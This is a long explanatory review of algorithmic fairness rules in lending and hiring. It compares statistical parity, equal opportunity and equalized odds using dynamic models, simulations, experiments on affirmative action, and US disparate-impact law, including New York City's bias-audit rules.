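They didn't study full equalized odds, which harms group B with these numbers. Nearly everyone who gets a loan in group A comes from the best band, and the lender can't tell which tenth of that band will default. Its false positive rate in group A is therefore high, about 38 percent, and it has to accept the same share of group B's defaulters. A more precise score for group A would reduce the harm to group B.

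Liu and colleagues identify a case where equal opportunity is safer than parity, though no ranking of the two holds in every case. In this case, group B's scores are distributed like the other group's but are lower by a fixed amount, and the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score. If lending to everyone above group B's average score would help the group, then for some group sizes parity lowers that average while equal opportunity raises it. Whenever parity raises the average, so does equal opportunity.

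Equal opportunity can also give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than it would get with no fairness condition, which parity never does. Suppose 30 percent of group B has a 90 percent chance of repaying and the other 70 percent has a 10 percent chance, while group A is split evenly between people with chances of 90 and 70 percent. With no fairness condition, the lender accepts only the people with a 90 percent chance, who make up 30 percent of group B and 50 percent of group A. They include 79 percent of the people in group B who would repay, but only 56 percent of those in group A. If group B is the minority, the most profitable way to equalize these true positive rates is to cut group B's lending rate from 30 to 21 percent.

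The case for parity is stronger if the lender systematically underestimates group B's scores. The lender then lends too little to the group under both parity and the unconstrained rule, and the extra loans that parity requires are more likely to go to people who will repay.

### From loans to jobs

The argument carries over to hiring only if people who fail at a job end up worse off than if they had never had it. Credit bureaus record defaults where other lenders can see them, but many employers never learn why an applicant left a previous job. Someone who leaves after six months may also have learned something useful. If failing didn't hurt workers in the example, the curve would never turn down, and parity couldn't lower group B's average.

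Rejection would also have to do little harm. Liu and colleagues show how to add an effect of rejection to the model, which matters for hiring because skills can fade during a long search for work. If every rejected person in group B lost 30 points, accepting 60 percent of the group would reduce its average by 7.5 points, while accepting 20 percent would reduce it by 13.5. The higher acceptance rate would then be better for the group, whereas it was worse when rejection was harmless.

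Employers may not be more cautious than applicants, either. A firm that pays only commission loses little when a new salesperson fails, but the salesperson may have given up a steady job. Jabbari and Wang call such applicants "extractive candidates", because accepting them is profitable for the decision-maker but expected to lower the candidates' scores. Where there are many of them, an employer can do active harm even under no fairness condition, and a condition that makes it hire more of them adds to the harm.

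Extreme over-hiring is less likely, however, when the number of jobs is limited. The lender above could make as many loans as it liked, so it raised group B's approval rate to match group A's. An employer with 30 jobs and 100 applicants from each group would reach parity by hiring 15 people from each. Whether the 15 from group B would succeed still depends on how many in the group are qualified.

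The model also reduces everything relevant about a person to one score, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult even for college admissions. It tracks a group's average score, which can rise because the group's best members did better, even if the share able to do a particular job stays the same.

### Parity only for first jobs

Even where parity helps, employers might have to maintain it forever, as in Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium. Hu and Chen propose a version that should eventually become unnecessary. People in their model first compete for jobs in a temporary labor market, where firms must hire the same share of each group. Those who are hired then move to a permanent labor market, where firms hire whomever they like. The rule applies to first jobs because anyone who doesn't get one can never get a skilled job.

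The two markets are connected by each group's reputation, which is the share of its members who have recently done good work. The process works as follows:

1. Before looking for a job, people decide how much to invest in education. This costs more for people with less ability and for people in a group with a worse reputation, who have less access to resources.
2. Firms can see how much each person has invested. They set a lower minimum for group B so that the same share of each group gets in. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, so the people who get in are equally able, but fewer of those from group B are qualified.
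3. Once hired, people choose whether to work hard, which is easier for those who are qualified. Firms in the permanent market look at workers' records and hire those whose results are about as good as steady effort would produce.
4. Good work by members of group B improves the group's reputation. Education then costs the next generation less, more of them qualify, and the two minimums move closer together until parity no longer changes whom firms hire.

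Suppose 70 percent of group A's new workers are qualified and 40 percent of group B's. Workers who work hard get good results 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are qualified. Workers who don't work hard get good results 60 percent of the time if they are qualified and 30 percent if they aren't. If 80 percent of qualified workers and 40 percent of unqualified workers work hard, then 75 percent of group A's new workers and 66 percent of group B's get good results. The gap is 30 points in qualification but only 9 points in performance, because effort partly makes up for lack of training.

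If a 9-point gap in performance leads to a qualification gap of at most 9 points in the next generation, the gap will soon disappear. Hu and Chen rely on this condition to prove that the groups always become equal, but the condition is open to doubt. If each point of reputation changed the share who qualify by 4 points, the next gap would be 36 points, and parity wouldn't stop the gap from growing.

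Workers in this model still have a reason to train under parity, because firms can see education directly and hire only people who reach the minimum for their group. Workers also have to keep performing well to stay in skilled jobs. Coate and Loury's employer, by contrast, sees only an imperfect test result and pays everyone it hires the same. Temporary parity is therefore most promising for jobs that have clear entry requirements and let later employers check how well someone did, such as apprenticeships.

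The government can lift the rule safely once the groups' reputations are equal. Reputations take longer to equalize if they depend on many years of past performance. If the rule ended early, education would still cost group B more, and a common minimum would again keep out more of its members.

Hu and Chen also prove that if firms want more skilled workers than they can find, the final outcome can leave group B better off, and group A no worse off, than under group-blind hiring or statistical discrimination. In that case, skilled wages stay at their maximum as more people from group B qualify. Some members of group A lose their entry-level places, but Hu and Chen argue that these people would not have kept skilled jobs in the long run. If demand for skilled workers were limited, wages would fall as more people qualified, and some workers in group A could lose out.

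Hu and Chen's proof compares equilibria, and they admit that hiring may not be fair to individuals or groups before the market reaches equilibrium. They didn't test the rule on data or ask whether equalized odds for first jobs would work as well.

### Aiming directly at later outcomes

An employer or lender could instead choose the rule that has the best effect on group B. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the group's average score as much as possible while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. The best policy is to lend at the rate where the outcome curve peaks, or as close to it as the limit allows.

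In the example where group B makes up 12 percent of applicants, the lender would lend to 40 percent of group B and still to 80 percent of group A. It would keep 97 percent of its profit, and group B's average would rise by 12 points. Under parity, it kept 70 percent of its profit and group B's average fell by 12 points. But group A's average would rise by 42 points, so a policy that does the most for group B can still widen the gap, in this case by 30 points.

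Jabbari and Wang's fairness condition requires the gap between the groups' average scores to be below a chosen level after the decisions have taken effect. They define the "price of fairness" as the share of profit that the decision-maker loses by meeting this condition. They prove that, in a single round, this price can approach 100 percent as the permitted gap approaches zero, even if the two groups' scores are almost identical at the start.

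Over many rounds, the lost profit can almost disappear. The decision-maker accepts everyone whose score is likely to rise, including people who are unprofitable at first. In the lending example, those initially unprofitable people have a 70 percent chance of repaying. The lender loses an average of half a unit on each of them, but their scores rise by an average of 7.5 points, and those who keep improving eventually become profitable.

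The proofs depend on favorable conditions. In one version, the people the decision-maker accepts hardly ever fail. In another, the decision-maker gives each person several chances before updating their score. The policy also never accepts people whose scores are likely to fall, so any part of the gap that comes from them remains. And it doesn't limit how many people the decision-maker can accept, whereas an employer with 30 vacancies can't hire everyone who would benefit.

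Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds, with invented scores from 0 to 100. They compared this investment policy with one that maximized immediate profit and two that limited the gap in every round. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned the most, even though the simulation didn't meet all the conditions in the proofs. The simulation shows that giving up immediate profit can earn more over time, but it doesn't show that parity is the best way to do this, because they didn't test parity or equal opportunity.

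#### When applicants are treated equally but apply at different rates

*Simulating Eutopia* does include equal opportunity. Its simulated lender serves 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on a standard income dataset in which men are richer. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, and people apply more often if their group is wealthy or has recently had many approvals. A learning algorithm maximizes profit, minus a penalty for inequality that grows while the groups are unequal and shrinks once they are equal. These are the average results of ten runs:

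| What the lender aimed for | Final gap in average wealth | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.50 million |
| Profit and equal true positive rates | 1,087 | 7.44 million |
| Profit and equal average wealth | 47 | 4.91 million |

The lender equalized true positive rates early, so the penalty for unequal rates soon faded. Men then applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The final gap was about as large as it was with no fairness condition, given how much the results varied between runs.

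Parity among applicants would probably have failed too, because a rule that compares applicants can't correct a difference in who applies. The researchers didn't test this kind of parity, but approval rates for men and women differed by only about 1 percentage point under equal opportunity.

The penalty on the wealth gap worked because the lender couldn't satisfy it while the gap was growing. Trying to raise the poorer group's average wealth without that penalty wasn't enough, and left a final gap of about 3,082. An algorithm that penalized the gap but ignored how its decisions affected future applications overcorrected, making women's wealth grow about five times as fast as men's.

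The simulation is also more favorable to generous lending than Liu and colleagues' model, because its defaults cost the lender money but don't reduce the borrower's wealth. If defaults had made borrowers poorer, lending to nearly everyone might not have closed the gap.

In this simulation, the lender could never drop its wealth target. The penalty kept changing throughout the 3,000 periods because richer groups kept applying more, which reopened the gap. In Hu and Chen's model, parity becomes unnecessary, and in Jabbari and Wang's model, people from both groups can reach a maximum score. A temporary rule is therefore more plausible where skill has a natural ceiling, such as passing a licensing exam, than in careers where each success leads to more opportunities.

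### Raising one group or lowering the other

The downsides of parity also depend on whether a decision-maker accepts more people from group B or fewer from group A. Valdrighi and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with 500,000 loan applicants, based on American credit scores. Twelve percent of the applicants were Black and 88 percent were white. A repaid loan earned the lender 1 unit and a default cost it 5. Repayment raised an applicant's score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150, and rejection lowered it by 50.

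In one version, the lender balanced profit against the rejection rate of whichever group it rejected more often, so it lowered the cut-off for black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the cut-off for white applicants at about 600. For any fairness weight below 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, some larger weight did at least as well on both profit and fairness in the next round, and better on one of them. When repayment raised scores by 150 points instead of 75, the cut-off fell to about 550 and the threshold for the weight rose to 0.27.

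In the other version, the lender balanced profit against the difference between the two rejection rates, which pushed it toward statistical parity. It now also raised the cut-off for white applicants, to about 700 when the weight on fairness was near 0.4. Because most applicants were white, the lender lost more from turning them away than it gained from black borrowers' improved scores. Its losses in the next round were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

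An employer with a fixed number of jobs is closer to the second case, since it can't hire more people from group B without hiring fewer from group A. An expanding employer could add jobs for group B without taking any from group A.

In the first version, generous lending paid off for the lender because borrowers who repaid moved to higher scores, which made their next loans more profitable. The results for the lender count only its losses after scores have changed, not those on the first round of loans. For borrowers, with these numbers, a loan leads to a higher score on average than a rejection does if the chance of repaying is above about 44 percent. If rejection did no harm, the chance would have to be above 67 percent.

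### When the people who are behind already have priority

In a simulation based on Swiss records, parity takes help away from the disadvantaged group. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, studied training and job-search programs for people who registered as unemployed in 2003. About 43.6 percent of women and 39.7 percent of men were still out of work a year later, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

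The researchers used half of their 64,296 records to train their statistical models and the other half for the simulation. For each person, they estimated the effect of each of six programs and predicted the risk of long-term unemployment. Starting with the people at highest risk, the simulation placed each person in the most effective program that still had room. The researchers repeated the simulation with risk scores that came close to satisfying statistical parity or equal opportunity.

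| Places available | Risk scores | Women unemployed long-term | Men unemployed long-term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | Unconstrained | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Five times as many | Unconstrained | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

Statistical parity also left larger gaps than the unconstrained scores. Women had higher predicted risks, so the unconstrained scores gave them more of the places in effective programs. Both fairness conditions made women's scores more like men's, which divided the places roughly equally and helped men and women by similar amounts.

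On average, computer courses and vocational training each reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, while job-search programs increased it by about 3. The most effective programs were also the smallest, so expanding them did more to reduce unemployment than choosing one risk score over another. This result assumes that the courses would work just as well with five times as many people. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that this might not be true if some participants got jobs at the expense of others. They also assume that the programs don't change who becomes unemployed later.

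Hiring usually works the other way around, because employers favor the applicants who seem most qualified. An unconstrained rule therefore gives group B fewer places than parity would. The Swiss result applies more directly to a training program that selects people because they are behind. Requiring such a program to accept equal shares of both groups would give group B less help than selecting by need.

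## How skills and hiring have responded to real rules

Models can show how parity might weaken the incentive to train, or how extra offers might build skill, but they can't show how strongly people react. Economists have looked for those reactions in laboratories, schools, village councils and employers' records. The rules they studied reserve places for a group, give its members a preference, or pay employers to hire them. These rules resemble statistical parity or a looser preference for one group. None of the studies tests equalized odds.

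### Workers and firms in the laboratory

In Coate and Loury's model, employers' low expectations of a group discourage its members from training. This effect is hard to isolate in a real labor market, where some employers may also be prejudiced. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created the same kind of low expectations among 268 participants at a California university. They divided the participants into firms and workers and gave each worker a color, green or purple. In each round, a worker decided whether to pay for training while a firm, which could see only the worker's color, decided whether to hire. Everyone could also see how often workers of each color had trained and been hired so far.

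Training normally cost 200 tokens, each worth one cent. After paying for it, a trained worker ended the round with 1,600 tokens if hired and 800 if not. An untrained worker got 1,400 if hired and 1,200 if not. The firm earned 1,600 by hiring a trained worker, 400 by hiring an untrained one and 1,200 by hiring nobody. Training was worthwhile only if the worker had at least a two-thirds chance of being hired, and hiring was worthwhile only if the worker was at least two-thirds likely to have trained. Workers could therefore reasonably skip training if they expected the firm not to hire them, and the firm could reasonably hire nobody if it expected workers to be untrained.

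Each session had four stages:

1. For ten rounds, training cost purple workers 600 tokens, so it never paid for them.
2. For another ten rounds, it cost everyone 200 tokens.
3. Firms then received a subsidy for every purple worker they hired. Some sessions paid 200 tokens for ten rounds, some paid 900 tokens for ten rounds, and some paid 200 tokens for twenty rounds.
4. The subsidy stopped, and play continued for ten more rounds.

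The table compares the stages just before, during and after the subsidy.

| Subsidy | Stage | Green trained | Purple trained | Green hired | Purple hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | Before | 86% | 50% | 89% | 52% |
| | During | 76% | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| | After | 80% | 48% | 72% | 42% |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | Before | 89% | 58% | 90% | 54% |
| | During | 78% | 69% | 72% | 86% |
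| | After | 83% | 59% | 78% | 52% |
| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | Before | 83% | 75% | 83% | 63% |
| | During | 74% | 88% | 69% | 85% |
| | After | 80% | 67% | 71% | 63% |

Ten rounds of higher training costs for purple workers started a hiring gap, and firms still hired them much less often than green workers after training cost both groups the same. During the subsidy, firms hired more purple workers and more purple workers trained, so the preference didn't discourage training here.

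Under the small, short subsidy, the hiring gap shrank from 37 points to 3. Purple workers' hiring rate rose by 18 points. The rest of the narrowing came from a 16-point fall in green workers' hiring rate, although the subsidy didn't change what firms earned from them.

When the subsidy ended, the gap returned. Dianat and colleagues report that the longer subsidy had somewhat more lasting effects, but their figures only weakly support this. In the sessions with the longer subsidy, firms hired 63 percent of purple workers both before and after it, and the share of purple workers who trained fell from 75 to 67 percent. The hiring gap narrowed from 20 points to 8 only because firms hired fewer green workers. These sessions also had smaller gaps than the others before any subsidy began.

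Participants' beliefs help explain why the gap came back. The researchers asked workers how likely they were to get the job and firms how likely the worker was to have trained. About 85 percent of decisions were the best choice given the participant's stated belief. Firms hired purple workers during the subsidy largely because of the payment, and their opinion of purple workers hardly changed. Judging by their beliefs, firms would have hired purple workers without the payment in only 42 percent of cases under the small, short subsidy and 47 percent under the large one, compared with 67 percent under the long one.

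Even the 900-token subsidy, which made hiring a purple worker profitable whether or not the worker had trained, didn't undo the effects of ten rounds of higher training costs. The subsidy also lasted ten rounds and was designed to mirror the original handicap. An hour-long laboratory experiment is a poor guide to how long such beliefs would last in a real labor market, but this one does show that people can respond to a rule without changing the expectations that made it necessary.

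#### When a preference reduced training

Other laboratory tests stay closer to Coate and Loury's model by giving firms an imperfect test result for each worker. One is the experiment that failed to produce a patronizing equilibrium, published as *Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008). A computer made all the firms' decisions, so the result is evidence about workers, not about how human employers would behave under parity or whether their beliefs would adjust.

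Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) used a similar design to study what happens when a preference ends. According to Dianat and colleagues, workers trained significantly more after the preference ended than while it was in force. This is the clearest laboratory evidence that a preference can reduce training.

The two experiments probably had different results because they reward training differently. In the experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, training helps workers only by improving their test results, so those who expect an offer anyway have little reason to pay for it. In the purple and green experiment, training earns a hired worker 200 tokens more and costs an unhired worker 400, so a better chance of a job always makes training more attractive. Many real jobs are somewhere in between, since skilled employees may get promotions or keep their jobs longer even if everyone starts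 on the same pay.

Preferences can also affect whether people compete at all. Dianat and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Niederle, Segal and Vesterlund in which affirmative action encouraged women to enter competitions. They also cite Bracha, Cohen and Conell-Price, who show that affirmative action can harm women by reminding them of negative stereotypes about women. Both results suggest that people react to what a preference seems to imply about them as well as to the change in their chances, though neither is about learning a trade.

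### Effort at school

Students have years to respond to a preference by changing how much they study. Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, tested this response with a randomized field experiment. They paid students based on their rank on a mathematics exam and tracked how much the students practiced on a mathematics website. A preference for disadvantaged students led most of them to study more and do better on the exam, but the most able students in the disadvantaged group did worse.

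Suppose studying raises a struggling student's chance of winning a prize from 0 to 5 percent in an open contest, but from 10 to 40 percent when some prizes are reserved for the student's group. The gain from studying is then 30 percentage points instead of 5. For a strong student in the same group, studying might raise the chance from 40 to 80 percent in an open contest, but only from 85 to 95 percent when some prizes are reserved, a gain of 10 points instead of 40.

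The decline among the best students matters more for qualification than for average scores. For example, in a group of ten students, nine might score 40 and one might score 82, for a job that requires 80. If a preference raises the nine to 45 and lowers the best student to 78, the group's average rises from 44.2 to 48.3, but nobody qualifies any longer. If the job required only 43, the same changes would raise the qualified share from 10 to 100 percent. Whether the preference narrows a gap in qualification depends on how demanding the job is. The experiment can't show which result to expect in careers, because the students were competing for cash on a single exam.

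A 2003 US Supreme Court decision provides evidence over a longer period. It confirmed that universities could consider race in admissions, which brought affirmative action back to three states, including Texas. *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) used nationwide scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, and detailed records from Texas. In Texas, racial gaps narrowed in grades, attendance and college applications. Most of the gains among minority students came from those in the top half of the test-score distribution.

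Akhtari and colleagues found the gains among the students whose effort the policy rewarded most, while in the mathematics contest the ablest students in the favored group did worse. The two findings seem compatible, because in both studies effort appears to have followed how much it could change a student's chances. Even with a preference, a good student hoping to attend a selective university still needs high grades, and the preference makes those grades more likely to be enough. A student far below the university's standard gains little from the preference.

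The SAT data also showed positive effects for white students, even though they were now competing against a preference. Some may have worked harder because places were harder to get. These gains raise skills overall but make the gap slower to close.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed in those three states at the same time. Texas also guarantees places at its public universities to top students from each high school, so the return of affirmative action may have mattered less there than it would elsewhere. Universities considered race alongside other factors and didn't have to admit every group at the same rate. The Supreme Court ended most such preferences in 2023. If students react to losing a preference as they did to gaining one, above-average minority students will be the most likely to reduce their effort.

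None of this shows how students fare once they have a place. Dianat and colleagues cite Sander, who reported in 2004 that affirmative action had several negative effects on African American law students. Other researchers have strongly disputed those conclusions. The dispute matters to whether offers themselves create skill, because a course or job that is too difficult might leave someone worse off than an easier one.

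### Hiring after the duty ends

For decades, an executive order required companies with US federal contracts to take affirmative action in employment. Workplaces became subject to this requirement at different times, and some later stopped being subject to it. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used these differences in timing to estimate that the requirement raised the Black share of a workplace's employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points over the first five years. In a workplace of 500 people, that is four more Black employees.

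The share kept growing at about the same pace after the duty ended. Another five years at that pace would bring the total increase to about 1.6 points. In the laboratory, by contrast, firms hired purple workers at or below the earlier rate once the subsidy stopped.

Miller argues that the gains lasted partly because employers had become better at screening applicants. As Carmody explains in a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, better screening should help Black applicants if employers had previously judged them less accurately than others. Affirmative action also gives employers more reason to invest in screening, because better screening can improve the quality of the minority workers they hire. The laboratory firms, by contrast, could see only a worker's color, so they could not learn to pick the trained workers in a group.

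Hardt and colleagues hoped that equalized odds, by requiring equal error rates, would push employers to find better tests. Miller's results suggest that pressure to hire more people from a group can also lead employers to better tests. Once an employer has a better test, it has no obvious reason to give it up when the rule ends.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Larger employers tend to spend more on screening and have a higher Black share of employees, but they differ from small employers in many other ways. Carmody notes that Miller's data couldn't rule out other mechanisms. For example, employees hired under the rule might have told friends and relatives in the same group about vacancies.

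Miller's figures also measure employment rather than qualifications. Suppose 20 of 100 Black applicants are qualified, and better screening raises the number of those 20 who get offers from 8 to 14. The employer hires more Black workers each year than it did before, but the qualification rate stays at 20 percent unless the extra offers lead more people to qualify.

In later data, however, the same executive order had no effect on hiring or on employment shares for any minority group. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* reports this result from contract and employment records for 2000 to 2014. Like Miller, it follows companies around the time they came under the rule, in this case when they won their first contract.

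Both findings could be correct, since the positive results come mainly from the late twentieth century. Employers without contracts may have adopted similar practices by 2000, or the government may have enforced the duty less strictly. Either way, Miller's estimate is not a reliable guide to what such a rule would achieve now. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the duty from all contractors at once. If better screening caused the earlier gains, workplaces that invested in it should keep much of the benefit.

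### Women in charge of village councils

Spillovers are central to the critics' case against equalized odds, because through them a shortage of offers can affect people who never applied. The best evidence for spillovers comes from India, where a 1993 law reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. Because the councils were chosen at random, villages with and without a reserved post should otherwise be similar on average.

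In *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, Beaman, Duflo and colleagues analyzed 8,453 surveys of 11- to 15-year-olds and their parents in 495 villages. They compared villages that had never had a leadership post reserved for women with villages that had one for two election cycles. In the villages that had never had one, parents had higher ambitions for sons than for daughters. This gap was 25 percent smaller in villages with two cycles of female leadership. The gap between boys' and girls' own ambitions was 32 percent smaller there, and the gap in schooling had disappeared.

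That last gap had been modest. According to J-PAL, a research network that evaluates policies to reduce poverty, boys in the never-reserved villages were 6 percent more likely than girls to attend school and 4 percent more likely to be able to read and write. Girls also spent 79 minutes a day more than boys on housework. Female leadership reduced this difference by 18 minutes, to just over an hour.

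Girls stayed in school, but Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job opportunities had improved, and concluded that the female leaders mainly served as role models. This counts against the idea, from Chung's model, that role models add little when people already know how the rule has affected their prospects. But female leaders might also have run the villages in ways that helped girls, and a survey of ambitions can't fully separate the two effects.

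The result supports the critics' second premise in one important respect, because a single reserved post affected the schooling of girls who had no direct connection to it.

But a woman who leads a village council is prominent and may influence hundreds of families, while one more accountant in a city may influence hardly anyone. The study also can't show how many such posts a group needs, or whether a leader whom people saw as unqualified would have the same effect. The difference between 15 jobs under parity and 7 under equalized odds may matter little if children only need to see a few people succeed, but it could matter a lot if they need to know someone personally.

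### Managers who expect less

Low expectations can also affect people who already have jobs. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2016), Glover, Pallais and Pariente studied cashiers in a French grocery chain who worked under different managers on different days. The cashiers' schedules were close to random, so they could compare similar workers under different managers. They measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to estimate how readily someone links a group with good or bad qualities.

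*Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of new cashiers in 34 stores who were on six-month trials with government-subsidized contracts. When minority cashiers worked under biased managers, they were absent more often, left earlier or stayed less extra time, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Majority cashiers' performance didn't fall in the same way. Glover and colleagues think minority cashiers' performance fell because biased managers had less contact with them, and they then made less effort.

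Minority and majority cashiers performed equally well across all their shifts, but minority cashiers did significantly better on days with unbiased managers. Anyone comparing only the two groups' averages would have missed this. The company may have set a higher standard when hiring minority cashiers, which would explain why they did better under fair conditions, though comparing shifts can't prove that it did.

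Equalized odds is difficult to apply because an employer has to decide who counts as qualified. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants from a group could do the job well under a fair manager, but 10 of them would end up with poor performance records because of biased managers. The employer hires 18 of the 30 whose records would be good and 1 of the other 10. Its true positive rate is 18 out of 30, or 60 percent, if records determine who is qualified, but 19 out of 40, or about 48 percent, if ability does. If the other group's rate is 60 percent on both measures, the employer appears to treat qualified people equally when it doesn't.

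Hiring every applicant for a trial would supply the missing records of rejected applicants, but it would not solve this problem, because the trial would go worse for some people than for others. Better management could raise the group's measured performance without any change in the hiring rule.

The study is limited as evidence on entrenchment because it covers one chain and short trials in a job that people learn quickly. It also measures day-to-day effort, whereas a gap in qualification depends on whether people acquire skills over years. The cashiers could do better as soon as they had a different manager, but a trainee who spends a year with little attention from a supervisor might not recover so easily.

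### What the results suggest about equalized odds

Several of these studies support the premise behind the best defense of equalized odds, that people invest more when it improves their prospects. Students worked harder when effort was more likely to win them a prize or a college place, and purple workers trained more when firms became more willing to hire them. This does not establish that equal incentives would produce equally qualified groups. Purple and green workers had the same training costs after the first stage, yet their training rates still differed because firms and workers expected the earlier pattern to continue.

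The purple and green experiment can't show whether statistical parity or equalized odds works better. The firms saw only a worker's color, so trained and untrained workers of the same color got offers at the same rate, apart from luck. If firms hired both colors at the same rate, they therefore satisfied both rules.

The rules would require different hiring only if the firms had some information about who had trained. Suppose 80 percent of trained workers and 20 percent of untrained workers in each group pass a test. Hiring everyone who passes satisfies equalized odds. If all the green workers and half the purple workers have trained, firms hire 80 percent of the green workers and 50 percent of the purple ones. To reach parity by hiring more purple workers, they would also have to hire 60 percent of the purple workers who fail.

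The next table shows what a purple worker would gain from training after paying the 200-token cost. One column uses the payoffs from the experiment, in which trained workers earn more once hired. The other assumes that every hired worker gets the same pay, 1,000 tokens more than an unhired worker.

| Rule | Chance of an offer if trained | Chance if untrained | Gain when skill raises pay | Gain when pay is fixed |
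|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 80% | 20% | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Statistical parity | 92% | 68% | 200 tokens | 40 tokens |

Under the experiment's payoffs, parity gives purple workers many more offers and leaves them just as much reason to train, but under fixed pay it removes nine-tenths of the gain from training. An experiment that used only one of these pay schemes could therefore make one rule look better because of how workers were paid.

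A useful test would run both rules under both kinds of pay, with people playing the firms, and would last long enough for beliefs to change. The twenty-round subsidy changed firms' opinions more than either ten-round subsidy did, so a short experiment might underestimate the effect of any rule that works by changing what people expect.

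## What hiring software is actually made to equalize

Employers rarely seem to use equalized odds. When they build a fairness condition into hiring software, it usually concerns selection rates. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023), in *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, describe statistical parity as a common choice for hiring algorithms. One reason is that employers can't calculate error rates without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. The other is that American discrimination law starts by comparing selection rates.

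Parity on a shortlist means a group's share of the shortlist matches its share of a baseline population, and firms choose different baselines. Suppose women are 30 percent of all applicants but 40 percent of the qualified ones. A shortlist of 20 then needs 6 women if the baseline is all applicants and 8 if it is qualified applicants. According to Parasurama and Ipeirotis, LinkedIn's ranking tool for recruiters uses qualified candidates as its baseline. This approach is closer to equal opportunity than to ordinary parity, but LinkedIn has to decide who is qualified before anyone has done the job.

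### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 counts as "adverse impact" and can prompt an investigation, unless the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

An employer with equal error rates can fail this test badly. The employer in the earlier example accepted 80 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified ones in each group. Overall, it selected 45 percent of group A and 17 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.38. To pass without changing its treatment of group A, it would have to select at least 36 percent of group B.

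With the same error rates, the software would pass only if at least 37 percent of group B were qualified, instead of 10 percent. It could also pass by accepting 48 percent of unqualified applicants from each group, but then only 16 percent of its hires from group B could do the job well.

Failing the four-fifths rule isn't illegal in itself. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a court case:

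1. The person suing shows that a particular hiring practice causes the difference between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice that would reduce the difference.

The employer in the example has a good defense at the second step, because its screen accepts qualified people eight times as often as unqualified ones. A hiring rule that satisfies equalized odds can therefore be lawful even if it fails the four-fifths rule.

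The guidelines require evidence that a selection method works only when the method has an adverse impact. An employer with equal selection rates could therefore choose carefully in group A and at random in group B, as in the first example of parity, and never have to show how well it chose in either group.

Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. An employer whose test works differently in two groups therefore can't set separate cut-offs to equalize either selection rates or error rates, but it can still change the test.

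### Bias audits in New York City

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer can't use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), defines what an audit must calculate. The auditor works out a selection rate for each race and sex category and divides it by the rate of the most selected category. Here are the results for two employers from earlier examples:

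| | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A and B | 45% and 17% | 30% and 30% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80% and 80% | 54% and 30% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 10% and 10% | 6% and 30% |
| Ratio in the audit | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The second employer gets a perfect ratio even though its qualified applicants from group B have little more than half the chance as those from group A. Anyone who read only the two ratios would conclude that the first employer was the one treating group B badly.

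### Less federal pressure on selection rates

The four-fifths rule matters mainly because of disparate-impact liability. Under this liability, a hiring practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes a group without good reason, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing this liability, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

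In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumptively job-related, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job can make an employer liable.

If courts accepted this view, an employer with a 45 percent selection rate in one group and 17 percent in another would face little legal risk, provided its test was reasonable. It might face more risk if it changed the test to narrow the gap. Under the opinion, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Adjusting software to equalize error rates by race could meet the same objection, so weaker pressure for parity doesn't necessarily make it easier for employers to use equalized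 odds.

*The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that asked for it. People can still bring disparate-impact cases, and the opinion does not change state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Illinois, for example, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect.

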